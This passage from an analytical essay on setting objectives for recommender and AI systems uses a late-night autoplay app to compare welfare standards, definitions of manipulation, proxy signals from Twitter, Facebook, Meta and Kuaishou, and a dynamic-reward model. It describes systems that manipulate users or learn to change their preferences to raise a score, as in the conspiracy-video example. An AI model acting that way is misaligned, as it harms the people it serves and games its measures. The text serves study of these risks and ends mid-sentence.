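Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that this treats each person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside an error-prone shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in the inner agent. Even if people made no errors, the cafeteria's layout might still affect what they take. Someone in a hurry who knows all about cake and fruit may reasonably take whichever is nearer. Sunstein accepts that this can happen but thinks that in many standard cases a nudge changes only what uninformed or biased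 people choose, while informed people choose the same thing either way. In those cases, an operator can go by what informed people choose. The operator can test whether this holds for autoplay by telling some users about their late-night viewing and checking whether autoplay still changes when they stop.

More information also won't help when a person's aims change without any mistake to correct. Taking up a new way of life doesn't in itself make someone better informed, so a system that knows everything she knows still has to decide whether to follow her old aims or her new ones. People can also come to want only what their circumstances allow, which makes the problem worse over the years.

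An objective based on felt well-being follows how people feel rather than what they prefer. Sunstein's "direct inquiries into people's welfare" might work this way, though Sugden complains that Sunstein says little about how to define or assess welfare. Asking about feelings could distinguish between designs that people approve of equally. In Sunstein's example, Mary is happy with a cheap health plan if her employer enrols her in it, and would be equally happy with an expensive one if enrolled in that instead. If she would worry less about bills under the expensive plan, that is a reason to enrol her in it.

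How users feel depends on when the operator asks. The user of the video app is amused at 23:55 and tired at 07:00, and the operator can't tell from these feelings how much weight to give each. Feelings can also be comfortable for bad reasons, as they were for Orwell's hero. They seem more useful as a warning than as the aim. For example, if users approve of the app but feel worse on the days after using it, something is wrong with their approval.

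### Deciding well, and doing the job well

All the standards so far concern whether the person got the right outcome. In their article *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's own competence to choose. Boosts include training someone to read medical statistics and teaching a small trader a few simple accounting rules. By this standard, the objective should follow how well the user decides, including when the system isn't there. *Positive Alignment* (2026) similarly calls for public deliberation about which capacities AI models should cultivate in their users.

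Sunstein's *Misconceptions about nudges* doubts that nudging and boosting differ so sharply, because many nudges, such as calorie labels and risk warnings, are meant to educate. A more practical objection to boosting is that people don't want to be good at everything, and the user is unlikely to want a lesson in self-management at 23:50. The app could instead show her a week of bedtimes at breakfast and help her make her own rule, such as leaving the phone in the kitchen. Boosting is also less open to the circularity objection, because if she keeps to her bedtime during a week without the app, its screen can't be producing the result each night. Somebody still has to say what counts as deciding well, and keeping to a bedtime is only one possible standard.

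*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that a system should follow the norms of its role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, much as we expect a good doctor to do more than please patients. This is closer to current practice than it sounds. Companies train chatbots on ratings from paid workers and describe this as learning human preferences, but the workers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, which are standards for the job, rather than whether they would enjoy receiving it.

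On this account, a good assistant admits that it is uncertain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and stays neutral about which is best. It lets her values change through reflection or exploration without manipulating them, and it takes other people's interests into account. An assistant advising Thomas would set out the benefits and risks together and leave the decision to him, so it would never need to discover which answer he "really" preferred. That seems the right way to treat Thomas. The approach is less useful for the video app, because the app has to do something when a video ends, and anything it does will favour one outcome.

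The obvious weakness is that somebody has to write the job description. If a company calls its feed an entertainment channel, then playing the next video counts as good service. The proposal leaves such norms for society to settle collectively, and *Positive Alignment* asks for fair deliberation in which the people affected exchange reasons as well as vote. Until that happens, the operator writes the job description itself and should at least publish it.

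### Drawing values out by questioning

The last standard is based on the observation that people often can't state their values when asked. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. For example, if you are picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, caring that it is quiet enough to talk in expresses a value, but needing it to be open does not.

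To find such criteria, they had a chatbot built on GPT-4 interview people. When someone answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask what the participant paid attention to at a time when they lived by the value, or what someone they admire paid attention to. The result is a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit. They tried this with 500 Americans chosen to match the country by age, sex and politics. One subject was how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. Feeling represented did not correlate with how ideological a participant's opening messages were.

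An interview like this might show that the user of the video app wants half an hour to herself once the children are asleep, and doesn't care much about episodes. The app could then help her start that half hour at 22:45, which neither her bedtime nor her viewing record would have suggested.

But the interview is itself a choice environment, so the circularity objection applies to it too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to the model's biases. To find out which values people consider wiser, they showed participants stories about someone moving from one value to another, and GPT-4 wrote those stories to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant's agreement may show little more than that she can follow the story. Edelman and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the interview study, describe a similar danger in long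 conversations with AI systems, where it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from what they accepted at a model's suggestion.

Their best reply is that the cards rest on choices people have actually made, which are harder to invent than opinions. An operator could also repeat the interview some weeks later with a different model and check whether it produces a similar card. Systems that use structured values of this kind are still rare, and Edelman and colleagues rate their own approach as mostly theoretical when they compare it with others.

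### Limits on means

A good aim doesn't justify every way of reaching it. The app could get its user to bed by midnight with invented warnings about her heart. Most people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

The most influential account of manipulation comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Hiddenness matters because people can't consent to or resist influence they don't notice. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as a counterexample. An app that displays "Your friends will miss you if you leave now" hides very little, but the message is still manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle's survey of the field, which Piumsomboon summarises, distinguishes bypassing someone's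 deliberation, tricking them into false beliefs, and putting them under pressure that is hard to resist but falls short of coercion. The guilt trip is a form of pressure. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets are an awkward case even for this broader account, because they affect people without giving them a new argument, but many people don't mind them.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on, without choosing a definition themselves. They ask how anyone could measure each property in a machine.

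A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its training reward. To find such incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward and look for a path that runs through the person's behaviour or state of mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series because they will keep watching to justify the time they have already spent.

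On one definition, a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that effect serves an objective. Checking this usually requires access to the system's internal model of the world, which may not exist in a readable form. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a legal approach that instead infers intent from the designers, the purpose of the product, or effects that anyone could have foreseen.

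Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people about this, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them encourages them to say yes.

Judging whether a feed harms someone requires comparing it with an alternative, which could be random videos, videos in order of date, a competitor's app or no app at all. The choice among these is partly political. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts staying on a platform when one doesn't want to as harm, even if it only means putting off the laundry for an evening, because such losses add up over the years.

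| Property | What it means for autoplay at 23:50 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The score rises when she stays up | Little, unless the operator discloses the objective and how it trains the system |
| Intent | The system picks a video because it expects her to stay up | Almost nothing directly; whether the effect was foreseeable, yes |
| Covertness | She doesn't know why the next video started | A good deal, from the screens and from asking users |
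| Harm | She is worse off than without autoplay | Part of it, by comparing volunteers with autoplay on and off |

Operators seldom let outsiders look further. Carroll and colleagues note that a finding of manipulation would damage the company that permitted the study. They also note that Twitter published parts of its recommendation code but withheld the trained models, which an auditor would need most. They explain why a blanket ban on influence would go too far. A system that orders maths exercises is useful only because it changes what students believe, and the students may have asked for that change.

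An operator that wants others to be able to hold it to its limits should ban specific features as well as manipulation in general. Anyone with a phone can check whether an app shows guilt messages or hides its stop button. The general ban is still necessary because nobody can list in advance everything a learned system might come up with, but only the operator can enforce most of it.

### Should the app autoplay at 23:50?

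The answer depends on the standard, and also on whether the user has set a bedtime.

| Standard | She set midnight as her bedtime | She set no bedtime |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose | Yes, if she usually lets it play | Yes, if she usually lets it play |
| As judged by themselves | No, if she still regards staying up as a lapse | Undecided; she may be content either way |
| What she would want if informed | Probably no, if she underestimates how late she will stay up | Depends on whether the facts about her sleep would change her mind |
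| Felt well-being | No, if tomorrow's tiredness outweighs tonight's pleasure | The same |
| Ability to decide well | No; the app should pause and let her decide | The same |
| Norms of the role | No, for an assistant that accepted her goal | Disputed; an entertainment service might say yes |
| Values drawn out by questioning | No, if being rested turns out to matter most | Unknown until someone asks her |

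Once she has recorded a bedtime, the only standard that favours autoplay is a count of what she does at the screen, and that leaves out her choice to set the bedtime. The other standards tend to count against autoplay, but for different reasons, so they support somewhat different replacements. The app should show that the episode ends at 00:35 if the problem is missing information, and stop playing if the problem is self-control.

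Without a bedtime, the standards conflict. The easiest remedy is to ask her at a calm time of day. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account, but they warn that some answers would conflict directly with the platform's interests. Many users will skip the question, and for them the operator can compare the harm from each possible mistake. Turning autoplay off makes a user who wanted the next episode tap once, while leaving it on may deprive a user who didn't want it of 45 minutes of sleep. This comparison slightly understates the harm of turning autoplay off, because defaults influence people and some who would have enjoyed the episode will go to bed instead. But they can watch it the next day, whereas the others can't recover their lost sleep, so on balance autoplay should be off late at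 night.

The operator should also keep this setting out of training, at least for people who haven't stated a goal, because otherwise the system will learn which of them it can keep awake.

### The written statement of aim

The operator should write down its decision before anyone builds the objective, in terms specific enough to settle a case. "Be helpful" is too vague. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing, and explaining the ideas without the answers could all count as helpful, and the instruction gives no basis for choosing among them. A usable statement answers four questions, and for the video app it might read as follows.

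1. Whose interest does the system serve? It serves the person using the account, by the bedtime she has set. In other matters, such as which comedy to show at eight, it follows her choices on the screen. Where her bedtime and the company's revenue conflict, the bedtime wins.
2. Over what period? The system counts an evening together with the following day, so a pleasant hour that leaves her exhausted is a loss.
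3. Which means are excluded? The app doesn't start a video after the bedtime she set, send guilt messages, make false claims about health, or make stopping harder than continuing. It uses no influence that the company would be unwilling to explain to her on the screen.
4. Who may change it? She may change her bedtime whenever she likes, and may ask the app to hold any change made after 23:00 until the next morning. The company may change the other terms only by publishing a dated new version and telling her beforehand. The system itself may change none of them, and in particular may not infer a later bedtime from the nights on which she stayed up.

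## Choosing signals that stand for that judgement

The stated aim is for the app to count an evening together with the following day. Training requires a score $r$ for every screen and every user, soon enough to update the policy, and nobody can score an evening and the next day that way. The operator therefore has to use a proxy signal, which the system will increase whether or not doing so serves the aim.

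A signal can track the aim well until someone trains a system on it. Suppose that in the app's old logs, people watched longest on the evenings they enjoyed most, perhaps because they kept long sessions for free evenings. A system trained to lengthen sessions will search thousands of arrangements and find better episodes, but also cliffhangers and automatic starts, which lengthen sessions without adding enjoyment. The old correlation came from people who watched longer for their own reasons, so it may not hold after training.

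### One viewing record, two selves

Even an operator that cared only about its users' welfare could make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such an operator, which can see how much people consume but not what they get out of it. Each user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item it has just seen, and a deliberating self, which looks ahead. The model takes the deliberating self's view as the user's real interest. That is contestable in general, but it fits a user who has set a bedtime and still stands by it.

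1. While she still wants to watch, each episode is worth $v$ on average to her deliberating self. Whatever she would otherwise do in that time, such as sleep, is worth $W$.
2. After each episode she wants another with probability $q$. Otherwise she has had enough, and further episodes are worth nothing to her.
3. With probability $p$ an episode appeals to her impulsive self, and she starts the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content, as one might of potato chips.
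4. Her deliberating self decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it correctly estimates what will follow on average.

She wants $1/(1-q)$ episodes on average, and then watches another $p/(1-p)$ that she doesn't want. If $T$ is the number of episodes she watches and $S$ is her net benefit, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

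If the second expression is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. A higher $p$ raises viewing and lowers her benefit, while a higher $q$ raises both, but the operator sees only longer sessions in either case.

Take $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, so that she wants two episodes on average.

| Chance that an episode hooks her ($p$) | Episodes watched | Net benefit to her |
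|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

An operator that tests increasingly gripping versions sees viewing triple while the user's benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only $p$ varies, the version that maximises viewing leaves the user with zero benefit. If the operator goes just beyond that version, the user quits. The operator gets no warning, because viewing rose at every earlier step.

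More viewing can also reflect a greater benefit. If gripping episodes are also better, so that $v$ rises from 3 to 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, her benefit rises from 4 to 5. Viewing can mislead even without impulsiveness, when content takes longer to satisfy her but gives her less per item. For example, she might watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

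The user in this model forecasts her own behaviour correctly, so on average she never loses by opening the app. If, from the start, episodes were worth less to her than sleep, she would stay away. The model therefore can't describe someone who opens the app every night and regrets it every morning. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may play a major part in overuse, and cite *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, which also documents self-control problems with social media. They add that people whom experimenters induced to give up social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

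The model also leaves out the effect of other people's choices. A student may use an app because all her friends are on it, and still prefer that none of them had it. Her visits look like ordinary demand. A survey asking whether she wanted to keep her account would also miss the problem, because she wants to keep it as long as her friends keep theirs. The operator would have to ask whether she would prefer that nobody had the app, and few operators have much reason to ask that.

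### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gave people what they said they wanted. That February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

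Participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest ones, and the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations overall, 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and participants felt worse about that side after reading them. The ranked feed made participants feel more of every emotion the survey measured, including happiness. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a platform would want users to come back.

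Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's considered answers can reflect their partisanship, so a feed that follows those answers may narrow what they see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, much of the hostility disappeared and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase.

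The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. A platform could find civil tweets from the other side that weren't in that pool. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and the study measured a single moment in early 2023, so its effect sizes may not hold for today's feeds. The study is still good evidence that a ranking can increase use while hardly giving people more of what they say they want.

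### When Facebook counted better engagement

An operator might respond by counting only the engagement that seems to do people good. Facebook tried this in 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, because research suggested that passive viewing was worse for well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

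Facebook measured interactions with a point system. A like earned one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Later that year Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about what this rewarded. A BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. The formula, as Hagey and Horwitz describe it, gave a significant comment 30 points whether it was furious or kind. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before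 multipliers.

The change worked by Facebook's own standards. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But publishers and political parties had noticed which kinds of posts now reached more people. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Nobody could have predicted this from 2017 logs, because comments had not yet mattered so much to the people who wrote the posts. These outsiders changed the content themselves to suit the score, whereas in Kleinberg's model the content changes because the operator selects it.

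The internal evidence on how users felt is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites other company documents. Among users who received the change, 0.5% more reported the highest level of satisfaction than among those who did not. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

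These findings are compatible. When publishers post angrier material, it can reach people in both groups, so a comparison between the groups will miss at least part of the damage. The comparison is better suited to detecting a direct benefit to users. That makes the well-being result disappointing, because well-being was the stated purpose of the change.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed some partisan divisions growing for decades before such platforms existed. That fairly answers the charge that Facebook created the divisions, but the company's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the new formula rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking, came closer to answering that claim. He said that people find ways to exploit any optimisation,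 and that Facebook had a team to track down and reduce such problems.

That team proposed repairs. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting health and civic posts for being likely to draw comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending this change to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but told her, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI for its users' well-being, but the measure had become a reason to turn down a change meant to protect them. In 2021 the company began to give comments and shares less weight for political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects like this the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

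### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Cost and coverage | Main bias | Delay | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Almost free, every user | Favour a promising title over a good video | Seconds | Misleading titles and pictures |
| Watch time | Almost free, every user | Counts compulsive viewing as satisfaction | Minutes | Padding, cliffhangers, automatic starts |
| Return after weeks | Cheap to record, but needs long trials | Includes habit and the pull of friends | Weeks to months | Notifications and rewards for daily visits |
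| In-feed surveys | Very few answers | Wording, who replies, the mood of the moment | Seconds | The operator can choose a convenient question |
| Ratings on reflection | Fewer answers still | Memory, and the loss of people who don't come back | A day or more | Hard for producers, though a design can shape the judgement |
| Classifiers of content | Costly labels, then cheap for every item | Follow the raters' idea of quality, not the user's | Little once built | Producers learn what the classifier misses |

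Which signal looks best can depend on how long its effects are measured. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2012 YouTube began to maximise watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but over the long run more people kept coming back. When YouTube later demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week trial would have led both companies to the wrong decision, at least by their own standard of long-run use.

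Whether people come back is probably the best behavioural signal. In Kleinberg's model, the deliberating self decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive self may decide whether to stay. The number of people who choose to return therefore tells us something about welfare that session length doesn't. This argument is weaker when a notification or a friend's link brings someone in before she has thought about it, and habit weakens it further. Return also takes a long time to measure, and an operator whose revenue depends on visits has little reason to question it as a signal.

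Surveys ask people directly, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three kinds of "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that operators can exploit this sensitivity by trying different wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

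Since few people answer, platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. At one platform, such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak are unreliable for a single user and video, but they can still improve a ranking on average over millions of such pairs.

Classifiers score an item without considering its audience. They can catch things that engagement rewards, such as copied posts and clickbait, but someone has to define quality. Some platforms instead look at how varied the people who respond to an item are. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that content that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that engaged a uniform one. A single faction would find it hard to inflate this signal.

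Buttons such as "see less like this" let users correct the feed, as thumbs-down buttons do in chat assistants. Typically only a few percent of users click them, and some do so to attack others, for instance by reporting opponents' posts. Low use doesn't prove that people are content with what they have. According to a Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Even a small number of clicks can be valuable. When Facebook trained a model on clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post and used it in ranking, answers to whether posts were "worth your time" improved by 3.3%.

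### Training on survey answers

Two large operators published accounts of such training in January 2026. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta concedes that models trained only on engagement tend to recommend videos with high short-term value that miss people's true interests. Facebook therefore picks random viewing sessions and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It weights the answers to allow for people who don't respond. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main ranking model's existing predictions, and its score modestly raises or lowers each video's ranking.

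According to Meta's own figures, when its earlier rules for guessing interests marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. Meta also reported that, in a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks a more direct question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and allows the answer "uncertain". According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and users click on it less than 2% of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. If Kuaishou just added these answers to its training data, they would have little effect because behavioural records far outnumber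 them. Its engineers avoid this in three steps.

1. The main part of the model learns from behaviour which of two videos a user prefers.
2. A small additional part learns from the questionnaires alone. The main part can use what this part has learned, but training on behaviour can't overwrite it.
3. A further training term pushes the main part to rank videos that people called satisfying above videos that they didn't. The main part alone then orders the feed.

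In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of sustained value to users, but a week is too short to establish that, and videos that were harder to stop watching would also have raised watch time.

The timing of the questions leaves gaps. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once never give an opinion. Both companies ask during viewing, when people are most likely to be acting on impulse. The user of the video app is still awake at 00:20 because the episode matches her interests and satisfies her, so she could truthfully report both.

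Operators also tend to judge a survey by how well it agrees with behaviour. Li and colleagues defend their questionnaire partly by noting that people who call a video satisfying also engage with it more than usual. *Retentive Relevance* goes further and presents a survey measure whose chief merit is that it predicts whether people will return the next day. Some agreement is reassuring, since answers unrelated to anything people do would probably be noise. But operators use surveys because behaviour can mislead. If they keep whichever question best predicts use, they will get a more accurate engagement signal, but may discard a question that would have shown where behaviour was misleading them.

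The surveys are still an improvement on clicks. At Meta, fewer people gave low ratings, and posts that broke the rules became slightly rarer. But neither company reports asking users whether they were better off the next morning.

### Checking a proxy before training on it

An operator can find many of these faults cheaply, before a system has learned to exploit them.

1. Write the question that comes closest to the aim, and ask it when the aim says the answer counts. The video app might ask at nine in the morning, "Did you stop watching last night about when you wanted to?" It should ask a random sample, including people who closed the app early or didn't open it. Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins, but that leaves out everyone who never returned. The answers will be too few to train on, but they can serve as a reference for checking cheaper signals.
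2. Compare each cheap signal with the reference where the signal is highest, as well as on average. Training pushes towards the extremes, and the relation there may be different. Facebook found that posts in the top one or two percent by reach were less often "good for the world" than the average post, and more often bad for it.
3. See how the reference answers change with session length. In the example with $p = 0.75$, evenings of three episodes leave the user 2.2 better off on average, evenings of five leave her 1.7 better off, and evenings of ten leave her 1.5 worse off. With $p = 0$, each further episode would have added 2. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if reported benefit rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the operator should not train on viewing time.
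4. Insert a pause between episodes for some users. People who still want to watch will mostly carry on. If many leave as soon as the app gives them an occasion to decide, they had probably been watching on impulse.
5. Ask someone to raise the signal without serving the aim. If the app scores itself by whether she has closed it by midnight, she may close it and open another one. A producer may end every episode on a cliffhanger. The operator itself might start asking the morning question only on Saturdays, when people can sleep in. It should therefore fix the wording, the timing and the sample in advance, and keep all of them out of the system's control.
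6. Train a small version on the signal and judge it by the reference answers, which must stay out of the training data. Meta and Kuaishou trained on a question and then reported better answers to the same question, which might show only that the system had learned what earns a good answer. The trial should run for months, and the operator should decide beforehand what result would make it abandon the signal.

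The last step needs many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual formula, detecting an effect of 0.05 four times out of five takes about 6,300 answers per group. If only 2% of people reply, the operator has to ask more than 300,000 people per group. Narrow questions help, because a ranking change is far more likely to affect when someone stops watching than how satisfied she is with her life.

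## Removing the reward for changing people

Suppose that enough people answered the video app's morning question, "Did you stop watching last night about when you wanted to?", for the operator to train on it. Suppose also that a user answers honestly and that a yes means she had a good evening. To take invented figures, she wants to stop at midnight and does so on 60% of nights. The app can raise her share of yes answers to 70% by helping her stop at midnight, or to 90% by gradually getting her to think of half past twelve as a reasonable bedtime. The app can therefore increase the signal most by changing what she wants, even though the signal is about as good as a signal can be.

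Any measure of a person's satisfaction rises when she becomes easier to satisfy, so asking her a better question about it won't remove the reward for changing her. The operator has to decide which version of her should judge the outcome, such as the person she was before the system influenced her or the person she is afterward.

### A decision process in which the person changes

Engineers who use reinforcement learning usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward MDP has five parts:

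$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of external states, such as the time of night and what the app has already shown.
- $\Theta$ is the set of reward parameters $\theta$. Each one stands for a "cognitive state" of the person, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as the videos the app could offer.
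- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the transition rule. It gives the probabilities of the next external state and the next cognitive state together, so one action can move both.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a family of reward functions, one for each $\theta$. It gives the value that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ puts on a step.

A person in one cognitive state can evaluate steps that happen while she is in another. At breakfast, the user can say what she thinks of an episode at 23:55, although she will see it differently then. Each step therefore has several scores, one from each state, and an objective has to specify which of them count.

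An ordinary MDP can include the person's cognitive state in $s$, but the operator still has to choose which reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express that choice once the operator has made it. So their formalism doesn't solve anything by itself, but it makes the choice hard to overlook.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He has these scores for each step:

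| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob applies his own scores even to times when he would be the other version. Bob as he is now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the conspiracy theorist he could become wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous".

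Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly score each step by the user's engagement at that step. In effect, the person as he is at that moment does the judging:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first conspiracy video scores −100, because Bob still dislikes such things when it arrives. Each later one scores +100.

| Steps counted ($H$) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
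|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, the best policy is to convert Bob, against everything he wanted at the start.

The 900 points of delight Bob ends up with outweigh the 100 of horror only if a point means the same to both versions of him, which is hard to establish when neither can compare himself with the other. Adding up the points can also give odd results. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the person he would become scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Yet over ten steps inaction earns 50 points, while influencing him until the last step earns 185, because the changed person scores everything higher. It is hard to say that a system serves someone when it pursues a higher score against the preferences of both versions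 of him.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's tastes change anyway, so influence needs a baseline. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the path that a person's cognitive state takes, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of always doing nothing. The inaction baseline is the distribution of paths under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

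$$\Pr(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \Pr(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it changes the person from how she would otherwise have been. If even one optimal policy does not, the operator could use that one.

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers accidental side effects and welcome changes, so a good maths tutor has an influence incentive. Finding one is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive if being able to set the person's state, separately from everything else its actions do, would matter to its score. This requires a causal path to the score that runs through the person. Without one, the system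 may still change her, but only by accident.

"Doing nothing" is also an awkward baseline for a feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline in one example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For the video app, the fixed neutral screen that users saw when the operator first measured their bedtimes would work, though it isn't the same as having no app.

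With these definitions, Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the real-time objective. Suppose a person can be in only two cognitive states, a particular action moves her permanently from the original one to the other, and nothing happens by chance. Let $\bar r_{\text{changed}}$ be a long-run average reward that the system can reach after the change, and $\bar r_{\text{unchanged}}$ the best it can reach without it. If

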